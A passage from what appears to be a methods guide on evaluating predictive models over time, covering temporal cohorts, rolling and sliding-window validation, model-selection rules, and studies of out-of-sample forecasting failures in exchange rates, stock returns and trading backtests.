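The 2018 list of open restaurants is one example. Another is a test set of only the facilities that inspectors later visited, since nobody knew on the decision date which those would be. *Experiment Algorithm Deep Dive* says that Triage builds the cohort from the cases with outcomes if the user doesn't define one. *Using triage for a Project* describes a different default, so defining the cohort explicitly is safest.

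The analyst can check a cohort by applying the eligibility rule to a copy of the data that stops at the decision date and seeing whether it selects the same cases. Madugula and colleagues counted a firm as eligible if it had issued or received at least one invoice in the previous 90 days. That rule passes the check because it needs no information from after the decision date.

#### Designers who know what happened

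An analyst who builds a test for 2017 in 2018 may already know that violations rose in summer 2017, and may add an input for summer as a result. The software can't detect this, and a pretrained language model can bring in similar knowledge from its training text. Repeated testing can also inflate scores. Li notes that choosing the best of $N$ models can raise its score by up to about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard errors. For 200 models that is 3.3 standard errors, or 23 percentage points for a precision measured on 50 home visits. The actual inflation is usually smaller, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

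One check is to write down the plan before looking at any test results. Another, which Li recommends, is to keep a final stretch of data that has played no part in any choice. Madugula and colleagues fixed their main outcome, hypotheses and model settings in advance. They expected information about the network of firms to improve the forecasts, but on their main measure it raised the error from 1.61 to 1.77. Predicting zero for every firm did better than either model, at 1.39. If they had been free to change the plan afterwards, they might have found a measure that favoured the network. They did make one change, limiting each fit to 5,000 training rows after the full version ran out of memory.

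An analyst can't forget what they know about the past, so the surest check uses outcomes that haven't happened yet. The analyst scores the current cases, stores the scores and waits for the outcome window to close. In the Chicago example, that would take a year.

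## When several rolling cohorts are better than one later period

Even a careful test on one later period gives a score for only that period. If Chicago's inspectors were strict that year, the score reflects their strictness as well as the model's performance. Rolling temporal validation repeats the test at successive decision dates, so the analyst can see how much the score depends on the year.

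### One recipe, refitted at each date

A rolling test evaluates a procedure for building a model, which consists of the inputs, the learning algorithm, its settings and the rule for how much history to use. At each decision date, the analyst refits the model using this procedure and scores that date's temporal cohort, following the same rules on outcome windows and reporting delays as for a single split.

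The analyst refits the model once more before use, so the deployed version has no test score of its own. The analyst trusts it because the same modelling procedure did well in earlier tests, and a single later-period test is only one piece of evidence for that.

In the classic account, *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, Tashman (2000) recommends testing forecasts of a single time series by rolling the forecast date forward, re-estimating the model's weights each time and using several test periods, all of which make the test more efficient and more reliable. An example in a guide to forecasting software from the R Project shows the gain in efficiency. The series has 25 observations, and the first forecasts are made after observation 15. A single forecast date yields one forecast three steps ahead, while rolling the date forward yields eight from the same ten held-out observations.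 According to the guide, using several dates is also more reliable because an outlier or a sudden shift in level may make a poor model beat a better one at a single date.

### Expanding and sliding windows

At each date the recipe can train on all past data (an expanding window) or only on the most recent stretch (a sliding window). The two can behave quite differently. In the falling-weight example, the true weight is 1.0 in year 1 and falls by 0.1 a year, and the analyst has outcomes for years 1 to 5.

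| Test year | Trained on all earlier years | Trained on the latest two years | Trained on the latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| 6 (in use) | 1.36 | 1.09 | 1.04 |

The expanding-window scores for years 2 to 5 average 1.14, far below the year 6 score of 1.36. The average alone is a worse estimate of the year 6 score than a single test on year 5. But the scores rise every year, and a straight line through them gives 1.31 for year 6, which is closer than either. This is still too low because the error grows with the square of the gap between the old weight and the new one.

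The trend is visible only if the cohorts are large enough. With 1,000 cases a year, the line's slope is 0.07 a year with a standard error of about 0.02. With 100 cases a year, the standard error is about as large as the slope, so the rise could easily be chance. The trend also may not continue, and if the weight stopped falling after year 5, the line would be too pessimistic.

The model trained on the latest year has an error of 1.04 in every test. A single test on year 5 would also have given 1.04, but it could not have shown that the error was stable. Suppose the weight had instead been 1.0, 0.3, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6 over the five years. The test on year 5 would still give 1.04, but the errors in years 2 to 4 would be 2.96, 2.96 and 1.36. Anyone who saw all four errors would expect another bad year eventually.

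Sliding windows do badly when old conditions return. If the true weight alternates each year between 1.0 and 0.5, a model trained on only the latest year always has a weight that is off by 0.5, and its error is 2.00. A model trained on an even number of past years has a weight of 0.75 and an error of 1.25.

### How long a sliding window should be

A short window also leaves few cases to fit. In the falling-weight example with $h$ years of history, $n$ cases a year and $k$ weights, the expected error in the following year is about

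$$1+0.01\,(h+1)^2+\frac{k}{nh-k-1}$$

The middle term is the cost of stale data, and the last term is the cost of estimating the weights from $nh$ cases. With 20 weights and 100 cases a year, the results are:

| Years of history | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.40 |

Two years is best here. With 1,000 cases a year, the best choice is one year, with an error of 1.06.

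Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, worked out this trade-off for weights that change smoothly over a series of $T$ observations. The squared error from older data grows with $(R/T)^2$, where $R$ is the window length, while the error from estimation shrinks with $1/R$. The sum is smallest when $R$ is proportional to $T^{2/3}$. With ten times as many observations of the same period, the best window therefore contains about 4.6 times as many observations, but less than half as large a share of the data.

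The constant of proportionality depends on how fast the weights change, which nobody knows in advance. Their procedure first tests whether the weights change and uses the full sample if it finds no change. Otherwise it estimates the current weights by fitting a straight-line trend to each one, then picks the window whose ordinary estimate gives a forecast closest to the trend-based forecast. On US data the method improved forecasts of output growth more than forecasts of inflation, which fits their finding that the weights were more likely to vary in the output equations. In a short series, the initial test may miss a real change, and the analyst would then train on outdated data.

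### Trying several windows and reporting the best

Trying many window lengths and keeping the one with the best score can make one model seem to forecast better than another when it doesn't. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, measured this effect by simulating series of 200 observations in which neither model had an advantage. They used tests that should give false positives 5% of the time. When they tried every window from 30 to 170 observations and kept the most significant result, the false positive rate was 17.5% to 25.3%. With just five windows, it was still more than 13%. Five independent tests would have given about 23%, so the overlap between windows lowers the rate but leaves it well above 5%. The problem persisted in larger samples.

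Picking one window arbitrarily has the opposite fault, because a window that is too long or too short may miss a predictor that works for only part of the sample. Published studies of exchange rates had used windows of 93, 120 and 216 months, among others, and usually reported only one.

Rossi and Inoue compute the test statistic for every window length from 15% to 85% of the sample and compare the largest with a stricter threshold. For a two-sided comparison of two models, neither of which contains the other, the 5% threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.75. When they applied this stricter method to exchange rates, they found more evidence of predictability than with the usual 120-month window, mostly at short windows. That makes sense if the relations were unstable.

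Anyone forecasting deployed performance should choose the window length on early cohorts, as they would any other setting.

### How much the extra cohorts add

Several scores reduce the influence of luck, but by less than their number suggests. Suppose each of $K$ cohort scores has variance $s^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar S)=\frac{s^2}{K}\,\big(1+(K-1)\rho\big)$$

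The standard error of a precision measured on 50 home visits is about 7 percentage points. Averaging over four independent cohorts reduces it to 3.5 points. If the cohorts' scores have a correlation of 0.5, four cohorts reduce it only to 5.5 points and ten to 5.2, and adding more cannot reduce it below 4.9. Scores are correlated when the same restaurants appear in each cohort or when the outcome windows overlap, as they do in a year of monthly lists.

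Using several cohorts helps more when comparing recipes than when estimating one recipe's score. An unusual year tends to raise or lower all the recipes' scores together, so most of its effect cancels when one recipe's score is subtracted from another's for the same year. If two recipes' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of their difference is about 0.63 times that of either score. It is therefore better to compare recipes cohort by cohort than to compare two averages with separate margins of error.

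A study of attacks on power grids shows both the value of several cohorts and the problem of overlap between their test periods. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest to tell five kinds of attack from normal operation, using 1,529 half-second slices of network traffic and electrical measurements. At eight points, from 50% to 85% of the way through the recordings, they refitted the model on all earlier data and tested it on the next 15% of the recordings. They scored it by macro-F1, the average over the six classes of a measure that combines precision with the share of true cases found. A perfect model scores 1.

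The eight scores averaged 0.88 ± 0.06, ranged from 0.77 to 0.97, and generally fell over time. A single test on the last 25% gave 0.80, and shuffled cross-validation gave 0.96. Hoque and colleagues take 0.88 as their estimate of performance over time and treat 0.80 as pessimistic. But if the decline is real, 0.80 is the better guide to the next period, for the same reason that 1.25 was a better guide than 1.14 in the falling-weight example. The rolling test is useful here mainly because it shows that 0.80 was part of a decline and probably not just the result of an unlucky split.

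Eight dates evenly spaced between 50% and 85% are five percentage points apart, so neighbouring test blocks share two-thirds of their cases. At most three of the blocks can be entirely separate, so the evidence for a decline is weaker than eight scores would suggest. The recordings also last only minutes, and each kind of attack has its own recording. Hoque and colleagues warn that the model may have learned to recognise the recording instead of the attack, and splitting by time within the recordings cannot rule this out.

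They also tested four other kinds of model the same way. A neural network that takes the current slice and the four before it as input scored highest under shuffling (0.99), but in the rolling test it scored 0.87, behind boosted trees (0.89) and the random forest (0.88).

### How many past cohorts to average

When scores drift, the analyst has to decide how many to average. A few recent cases give a noisy estimate of current performance, and many older ones give an outdated estimate. In the falling-weight example, the expanding-window model has an error of 1.25 in year 5. With 100 cases a year, the year-5 score alone would typically be off by 0.18, and the average of all four scores would be off by 0.14. With 1,000 cases a year, the year-5 score would typically be off by 0.06 and the average by 0.12.

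Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, devised a rule that makes this choice from the data. For each window of the latest $j$ periods, it computes the average loss $\hat\mu_j$ and an allowance for sampling noise $\hat\psi_j$, which was about 2.4 standard errors in their experiments. It then compares each window with all the shorter ones:

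$$\hat\phi_j=\max_{i\le j}\Big(|\hat\mu_j-\hat\mu_i|-\hat\psi_j-\hat\psi_i\Big)_+$$

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If a long window's average differs from a short window's by more than noise can explain, the older data are probably stale, and $\hat\phi_j$ measures how stale. The rule picks the window with the smallest $\hat\phi_j+\hat\psi_j$.

Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting estimate's error is no larger than their error bound for the best window, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. They assume that losses are bounded and cases are independent, but assume nothing about how the process changes. If the process was stable for the last ten periods and different before, the rule does about as well as if the analyst had known to use those ten.

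Their rule scores one fixed model on held-out cases from past periods. An analyst could also apply it to the scores of a refitted recipe, but the proof does not cover that case. If each of the expanding-window scores above equaled its expected value, the rule would behave as follows.

| Cases per year | Years averaged | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.14 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1.21 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1.25 |

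With 1,000 cases a year, the rule is too cautious, since year 5 alone would give a better estimate. Even with unlimited data, its estimate would reach only 1.25, below the 1.36 in year 6, because it estimates the error in the latest period with known outcomes and not in the next one.

To choose between two models, Han and colleagues apply the adaptive rule to the difference between their losses. To choose among many, they run a knockout tournament of these comparisons. They tested this on the weekly share of arXiv machine-learning papers that concern deep learning, over 200 weeks, and on 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months. In each period they chose among several models, using either the adaptive rule or the validation error over the latest 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 periods. The table shows the average error of the chosen models. For the papers, this is the squared error beyond the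 unavoidable minimum, in thousandths. For the apartments, it is the squared error in the logarithm of the price.

| Periods used to choose the model | Papers | Apartments |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 1 | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| Latest 4 | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| Latest 16 | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| Latest 64 | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| Latest 256 (all) | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Adaptive rule | 2.4 | 0.071 |

The best window for the slowly drifting papers was 64 weeks. For the apartments, where prices moved more abruptly, a 64-month window gave an error about a third higher than a four-month window. The adaptive rule was close to the best for the apartments but about 40% worse than the best for the papers. A fixed window of 16 would have done equally well on both, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

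The rule does not account for seasons, which Han and colleagues leave for future work. Last July's cohort may be more useful than last month's for predicting a restaurant model's performance next July, but the rule cannot skip the months in between.

### Outcomes that take years to arrive

Rolling cohorts need more years of data when outcomes take longer to observe. Esbenshade, Vitale and Baker (2024), in *Non-Overlapping Leave Future Out Validation (NOLFO)*, studied models that predict in ninth grade, the first year of American high school, whether a student will graduate four years later. Many studies train on one year's ninth graders and test on the next year's, but when the second group starts ninth grade, nobody knows yet whether the first group will graduate. The paper's method requires the test cohort's inputs to come after the training cohort's outcomes, so a model trained on the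 ninth graders of 2015 can be tested on those of 2019 at the earliest.

One such test needs eight years of records, and four successive annual tests need eleven. A single test of predictions made in first grade needs 24 years.

Esbenshade and colleagues had records on about 740,000 students in 76 school districts, from 2005–06 to 2022–23. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen student who had the outcome above a randomly chosen one who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. In a rolling test with a new model each year, the three best methods (logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees) scored between 0.8 and 0.9 throughout.

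They also fitted models once, on the ninth graders of 2006, and scored them on every cohort up to 2020. A random split of the 2006 data gave 0.85 or 0.86 for the three methods. On the 2020 cohort, the random forest scored 0.84, the boosted trees 0.83 and the logistic regression 0.78. For the pooled districts, cross-validation within a year would have given a reasonable estimate of much later performance. They conclude that providers may not need to refit every year.

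This is good evidence that long use doesn't necessarily ruin a model, but AUC depends only on how the model ranks students. If the pandemic had lowered everyone's chance of graduating by a similar amount, the predicted probabilities would have been too high and the AUC would have hardly changed. Many of the inputs were also normalized by year, which may have protected the models from general shifts in grades and attendance.

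The results were also less reassuring for single districts. The team examined four large districts separately, and one district's model had an AUC that fell quickly, even during the three years that supplied its training data. Models are most likely to decay when the dataset is small, which is also when an analyst is least likely to have eight years of records to check for it.

### Choosing a recipe from several cohorts

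Testing on several cohorts gives each recipe several scores, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing a recipe from them. Suppose three recipes have the following precision at capacity, in percent, over five years. The recency-weighted average gives year 1 a weight of 1, year 2 a weight of 2, and so on.

| Recipe | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Average | Recency-weighted | Worst year |
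|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 58 | 56 | 44 | 42 | 52.0 | 48.7 | 42 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 49 |
| C | 40 | 42 | 46 | 54 | 56 | 47.6 | 50.5 | 40 |

A does best on the plain average, C on the recency-weighted average and B in the worst year. The plain average is right if the years are interchangeable and the differences between them are noise. Weighting recent years more is right if conditions have changed permanently. Choosing by the worst year suits an agency if one very bad year would do more harm than several good years could offset.

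DSSG's *Model Selection Concepts* recommends balancing performance and consistency by choosing a model that reliably does well, even if it isn't always the best. Here that would be B. Triage has a filter for this, which removes any recipe that does too badly in a single period. DSSG's example drops any recipe whose precision among the top 50 cases is ever below 0.5, or ever 0.3 or more behind the best recipe's. In the table, a floor of 45% would leave only B.

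Triage can also test the selection rules. DSSG defines a rule's regret as how much worse the recipe it selects performs in the next test period than the best recipe for that period. The analyst applies each rule to the cohorts available at each date and records its regret a year later.

| Rule | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average so far | 0 | 0 | 10 | 14 | 6.0 |
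| Best worst year so far | 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 4.3 |
| Best in the latest year | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |

None of the rules predicts the change in year 4, since A had led in every earlier year. They differ only in how quickly they recover from it. Picking the latest winner looks best here, but that result depends on one change. In a stable process with noisy scores, the same rule would switch recipes because of random variation. Triage also includes a rule that picks recipes at random, as a baseline. With only four replays, an analyst has little evidence for preferring one sensible rule to another, and trying many rules is another search that can overfit.

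The winning recipe's scores probably overstate its performance, so the analyst can leave the last cohort out of the selection and score only the chosen recipe on it, once. In the example, all the averaging rules would choose A based on years 1 to 4, where its recency-weighted average was 52%. A would score 42% on year 5.

That warning is useful, but the analyst left the most recent cohort out of the selection, and that cohort best shows C overtaking A. An analyst who now switches to C has no untouched cohort left on which to test it. The analyst could deploy C and treat the next cohort as its first fair test. Setting the last cohort aside is manageable with many cohorts but a hard choice with two or three.

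### When several cohorts are worth the cost

Testing on several cohorts is most useful when the ranking of recipes changes over time. In the table above, A beats C by ten points in year 3, but C beats A by fourteen in year 5, so a single test would favor a different recipe depending on the year. If the same recipe wins every year, the extra tests change only the analyst's confidence, but the analyst has to run at least a few of them to find that out.

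Rolling cohorts also help when each test period is small. If the cohorts are mostly independent and the process has not changed much, six cohorts of 50 home visits may be enough to distinguish a precision of 40% from 45%, which one cohort can't do.

Several cohorts can also capture seasonal changes that a single later period misses. Chicago's autumn test, for example, missed the summer rise in temperature-related violations. If the city made a new list every month, it would need decision dates throughout at least one year, and ideally two, to tell whether poor results in July were a one-off or part of a seasonal pattern.

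A rolling test is also more realistic when a model is refitted routinely. An organisation that refits its model every January will use a succession of models, and the rolling test measures how well such a succession performs. It tests the refitting process too, which can fail because a data source has changed or an input has disappeared.

One later period is enough when there is little history. With three years of records and a one-year outcome window, a second test date would leave almost nothing to train on, and the score on that date would mostly reflect the small training set.

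Older cohorts are also of little use when they belong to a regime that has ended. In Chicago, tests on 2013 or 2014 would show only how well a recipe predicted violations under the old food code. A single test under the new food code is more informative than five under the old one, unless the city can translate the old violation codes into the new ones.

A rolling test can also require too much computation. Comparing 200 recipes at eight dates takes 1,600 fits, which is easy for a logistic regression but may be impossible for a large neural network. In use, someone must also check and approve each new model. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared refitting policies on 1.35 million loans, scored in nine annual cohorts from 2010 to 2018. Refitting only when the data had drifted enough cut the cost by about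 73% compared with refitting every year on a three-year sliding window, with a modest loss in AUC. But they assumed the cost of each action, setting refitting at five times the cost of adjusting the model's probabilities. They also chose the policy's thresholds after seeing the results for the same nine years, so its advantage in a tenth year would probably be smaller.

When repeated refitting is impractical, the analyst can fit the model once at an early date and score it on each later cohort, as Esbenshade and colleagues did with the class of 2006. This shows how quickly the model's performance declines, but not whether refitting would have helped.

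## Do the models that fit the past best also predict best?

Economists have compared in-sample fit with later-period tests since the 1970s. Many models that fitted the past well forecast badly, and economists disagree about why. One explanation is that the relations between the variables changed, in which case the models had a real fault. Another is that the later-period tests were too weak to detect real effects, so some good models looked worse than they were.

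### Exchange rates

After the major currencies began to float in March 1973, economists built models that explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, income and interest rates. The models fitted the data reasonably well. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested whether they could also forecast.

Meese and Rogoff fitted three exchange-rate models to monthly data up to November 1976 and forecast rates one to twelve months ahead. They then added a month of data, refitted the models and forecast again, repeating this until June 1981. The benchmark was a random walk, which predicts that the rate will stay where it is today. The models had a large advantage because their forecasts used the actual later values of money supply, income and interest rates, which no real forecaster would have known.

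In the main comparison, none of the three models had a smaller typical error than the random walk at any horizon. The table shows the root mean squared error, in percent, of twelve-month forecasts from versions of the models that used price levels instead of money supplies.

| Exchange rate | Random walk | Flexible prices | Slowly adjusting prices | Slowly adjusting prices and trade balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
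| Dollar/mark | 13.0 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| Dollar/yen | 18.3 | 21.8 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| Dollar/pound | 10.0 | 12.5 | 12.3 | 14.8 |
| Dollar against a trade-weighted average | 8.7 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The random walk's own forecasts were poor, with a typical error of 18% for the yen. Meese and Rogoff tried many model variants, and a few beat the random walk for one currency at one horizon, but none did so consistently.

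Noisy estimates of the weights could have caused the failure, since the first fits used less than four years of data. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, therefore took the weights from economic theory and earlier research and estimated only the intercept. They tried 150 combinations of values for the simplest model and 660 for the most elaborate. No combination beat the random walk at horizons under twelve months. At three years, the best combinations for two of the models cut the error by about half. Meese and Rogoff warned that this was essentially an in-sample result, because they had chosen those combinations by their forecast errors.

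The dollar models did somewhat less badly in the early 1980s, according to a follow-up, *Was it Real?*. Ince, Molodtsova and Papell list several more recent papers in which other models, based on the Taylor rule, beat the random walk. The Taylor rule is a formula for how central banks set interest rates in response to inflation and output.

### Stock returns

Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, ran a similar test on the equity premium, which is the return on the S&P 500 minus the interest rate on short-term government debt. Most of their annual models used a single predictor from earlier papers, such as the ratio of dividends to share prices. The forecasts started 20 years into each predictor's record and ended in 2005, and each used only the data up to its date. They compared each forecast with the average premium up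 to that date, so an R-squared above zero on later data means the model predicted better than that average.

Twelve predictors were not significantly related to the premium even over the full sample. The table gives the adjusted R-squared, in percent, of the five models that were.

| Predictor | Full sample, in-sample | All forecasts | Full-sample weights, last 30 years only | Forecasts, last 30 years only |
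|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book value relative to market value | 3.2 | −1.7 | −12.4 | −29.3 |
| Investment relative to capital | 6.6 | −1.8 | −8.1 | −18.0 |
| Net issuance of shares | 8.2 | −5.1 | −5.1 | −8.6 |
| Shares as a portion of all new securities | 9.2 | 2.0 | −10.4 | −15.3 |
| All predictors together | 13.8 | −139.0 | not given | not given |

Of the five models, the one with all the predictors had the best in-sample fit and by far the worst forecasts. Its typical error was about six percentage points a year larger than that of the historical average.

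Welch and Goyal also tried choosing models by their forecasting record. Each year, they considered every combination of the predictors and picked the one with the smallest accumulated forecast error so far. Models selected by this rolling test on later periods also predicted badly, with an R-squared of −22.5% overall and −43.4% over the last 30 years.

One predictor, a measure built from consumption, wealth and income, seemed to be an exception only when its weights came from the full sample, including the years to be forecast. Its R-squared on later data was then 16.8%, but it fell to −4.3% when Welch and Goyal built the measure only from data available at each date.

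Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021 and added 29 variables from 26 newer papers. The test favored the new variables, because its data included the periods in which researchers had discovered them. Even so, more than a third were no longer significant in-sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly. A small number still did reasonably well.

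The variables that forecast well also differed between studies. The share of equity in new securities issues had been the only single predictor, apart from the flawed consumption measure, to forecast significantly well in the first annual study. In an earlier draft of Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, with data to 2020, its R-squared on later data was −15.7% in one annual version and −0.3% in another. Investment relative to capital had failed in the first study but had an R-squared of 2.3% in the draft, though with quarterly instead of annual data. An investor who chose between the two using the first study's forecasting results would have picked the one that forecast worse in the draft.

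### Trading strategies

Investors usually judge a trading strategy by a backtest, which simulates how it would have traded on past prices. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 strategies with at least six months of later results. The strategies came from Quantopian, an online platform where people wrote and tested their own. Backtests are usually scored by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

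That weakness is partly due to the short test. An annualised Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, they would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results. But noise doesn't explain why a strategy's later results fell further short of its backtest when its designer had run more backtests.

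### Four explanations

Each of the usual explanations predicts something different.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Overfitting | Forecasts improve as data accumulate, and the problem disappears when theory fixes the weights |
| Unstable relations | Forecasts fail in particular periods, and the full-sample weights fit those periods badly too |
| Searching over many models | A model's success ends with the data used in the search, and more searching brings a larger shortfall |
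| Weak later-period tests | Forecasts are worst early on, when there is little data to fit, and the full-sample evidence grows stronger over time |

Overfitting explains much of the failure of the model with all the predictors, which started with more than a dozen weights and 20 years of data. It doesn't explain the exchange-rate results at horizons under a year, because fixing the weights in advance didn't help. It also doesn't explain the results for the single stock-return predictors in the last 30 years of the first study. Estimating one extra weight from 30 to 80 years of data should lower R-squared by about two points, and the adjustment for the number of weights lowers it by three or four more, but the actual figures ranged from −8.6% to −29.3%.

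The weak-test explanation comes from Inoue and Kilian, whose simulations showed how much power a test loses when the sample is split. Welch and Goyal accept that an in-sample test is better when the analyst is sure that the model has the right form and doesn't change. But forecasts that fail for lack of data should be poor at first and improve later, and these forecasts were good early and bad late. A weak test is an even less plausible explanation for the results with full-sample weights, which predicted worse than the average over the last 30 years even though they were fitted to the whole sample, including those years.

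Welch and Goyal also measured the power of the later-period test for predictors that were already significant in-sample, since nobody would propose the others. If the relation were real and stable, the test would have detected it 67% of the time for book value, 77% for investment and 78% for net issuance. It detected none of them. If the tests were independent, the chance of missing three real relations would be about 2%. The true chance is higher because the tests used the same stock returns. The simulations also assumed that each real effect was as large as its estimate, but estimates for significant predictors tend to be too large, and smaller effects are harder to detect.

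Searching is harder to distinguish from unstable relations, since both lead to good results followed by bad ones. One difference is that a predictor found by luck should stop working after the end of the data used to find it, and that date differs from paper to paper. Most of the models that Welch and Goyal studied performed poorly after the mid-1970s, although many of the papers proposing them appeared in the late 1980s or later. Much of the models' earlier success came from the recession of 1973–75, when the S&P 500 fell from 108 to 64 in less than a year. Searching could have contributed by favouring predictors that happened to fit that recession.

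Direct tests of stability favour the view that the relations changed. Using data from 1927 onward, Welch and Goyal rejected constant weights for all of the monthly models and most of the annual ones. Meese and Rogoff found that the relation between money, income and interest rates underlying all three exchange-rate models had shifted at each of the four dates they tested. In the trading data, by contrast, the link between the number of backtests and the shortfall points to searching as the cause. The fading of the newer stock-return variables fits either explanation, but it could also have happened because investors traded on the published findings until the profits disappeared.

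### Searching through later-period results

Inoue and Kilian argue that testing models on a later period doesn't protect against searching for a model that happens to do well, though many researchers assume it does. After a rolling test, the researcher knows how well each model forecast the held-back years, and can try another predictor and run the test again before publishing. The same selection can happen without anyone intending it, as when ten researchers each test one predictor and journals publish only the significant result.

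To see the size of the effect, suppose that 100 models with no skill each predict whether the stock market will rise or fall the next day. An analyst tests them on a later year of 250 trading days. Each model should be right about half the time, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. The table assumes that the models' predictions are independent.

| Models tried | Average score of the best one | Chance that the best one passes a 5% test meant for one model (55.2%) | Score needed to keep false alarms at 5% |
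|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 5% | 55.2% |
| 10 | 54.9% | 40% | 58.1% |
| 100 | 57.9% | 99% | 60.4% |
| 1,000 | 60.2% | almost 100% | 62.3% |

The best of the 100 models would typically score about 58% in the held-back year, which looks like a valuable discovery, even though its expected score in the following year is still 50%. Holding back the year removed the advantage that flexible models get from fitting noise in their training data, but a model could still score well in that year by luck.

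Suppose one of the 100 models has real skill and is right 54% of the time. It would have only a 13% chance of scoring highest, because some useless model would usually score higher by luck. Testing on four years instead of one would raise that chance to about 51%. Rolling cohorts therefore make it safer to search among many models, provided the skill lasts all four years.

Researchers can also search over the date of the split. Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, tested 21 predictors of stock returns at every possible split that left at least 5% of the data on each side. The conclusion about a given predictor often changed with the date, so a researcher could find evidence for or against it by moving the split.

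They recommend reporting the results for every split, or using the average or maximum test statistic over all splits. They found the thresholds for those summaries by simulating data with no predictability. The thresholds that Rossi and Inoue had already derived for the maximum were too lenient here. For a slow-moving predictor like the dividend ratio, the false alarm rate was 13% instead of the intended 5%.

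Kolev and Karapandza tested all 21 predictors jointly, allowing for the search among them, and rejected the hypothesis that none of them works. This result conflicts with Welch and Goyal's conclusion, but the two studies measured different things. Kolev and Karapandza's statistic adjusts for the error that estimating an extra weight adds to a forecast, so it can detect a relation that is real but too weak to improve forecasts. Welch and Goyal asked whether an investor could have profited.

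### Correcting for the search

The econometrician Halbert White published a correction in 2000, the reality check. It works out how good the best of many useless models would look by luck:

1. For each model tried, compute its average advantage over the benchmark in the test period, and note the largest.
2. Draw days from the test period at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. Draw them in runs of neighbouring days if results on nearby days are related, and use the same days for every model.
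3. Recompute each model's average advantage on the drawn days and subtract its original average, so that no model has a real advantage. Note the largest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the largest result is at least as big as the one in step 1.

Because the method tests all the models on the same drawn days, it accounts for their similarity. The threshold would stay close to 55% for 100 nearly identical models but rise to about 60% for 100 independent ones. Inoue and Kilian point out that White's theory assumes the test statistic is normally distributed in large samples. This assumption fails in their comparisons, where the larger model contains the smaller one, so they derived separate thresholds for that case.

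The reality check also requires a complete list of the models tried. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that trying a fairly small number of strategies is enough to produce a high backtest score, and criticizes analysts for rarely reporting how many they tried. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) notes that a computer can go through millions of versions of one strategy. For a published predictor, the list would have to include the attempts of everyone who worked on the question.

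David Bailey, Jonathan Borwein, Marcos López de Prado and Qiji Zhu proposed a different measure, the probability of backtest overfitting. The analyst records every model's results on every date and divides the dates into, say, 16 consecutive blocks. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight blocks for selecting the best model and leave the other eight for testing it. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the selected model ranks below the median on the test blocks. It should be about 50% for 100 models with no predictive skill, and close to zero when one model is much better than the rest.

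This measures whether the method of choosing a model works, which is what an analyst with many candidates needs to know. But it ignores the order of the blocks, so half or more of the splits may use later data to choose a model and earlier data to test it. If a predictor worked until 1975 and then stopped, most splits would have years from before and after the change in both the selection data and the test data. The chosen model could rank well repeatedly and still be useless for predicting what happens after the data end.

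López de Prado's combinatorial purged cross-validation can also mislead when an analyst tries many strategies. The analyst divides the history into, say, six blocks and tests on every possible pair, training on the other four after the usual purging. This takes 15 fits and tests each block five times, which gives five complete simulated histories. Five histories give a better idea of how much luck affects a single backtest, but they all cover the same market events, and most of the fits include data from after a test block. If someone tries 100 strategies and keeps the one with the best average over the five histories, that average is still likely to overstate how well the strategy will perform.

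Holding back a final period and testing on it only once is simpler. In the example above, the useless winner would have only a 5% chance of passing the 55.2% threshold in a fresh year, however many models the analyst had tried before. But the test has low power, since a model that was right 54% of the time would pass little more than a third of the time. Researchers may also remember what happened in the period, and The Economist's *False Hope* (2015) gives the example of strategies that avoid bank stocks in 2007 and 2008. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor, told the magazine that waiting for new results is the only true test, but few investors have the patience.

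### Comparing models and comparing forecasts

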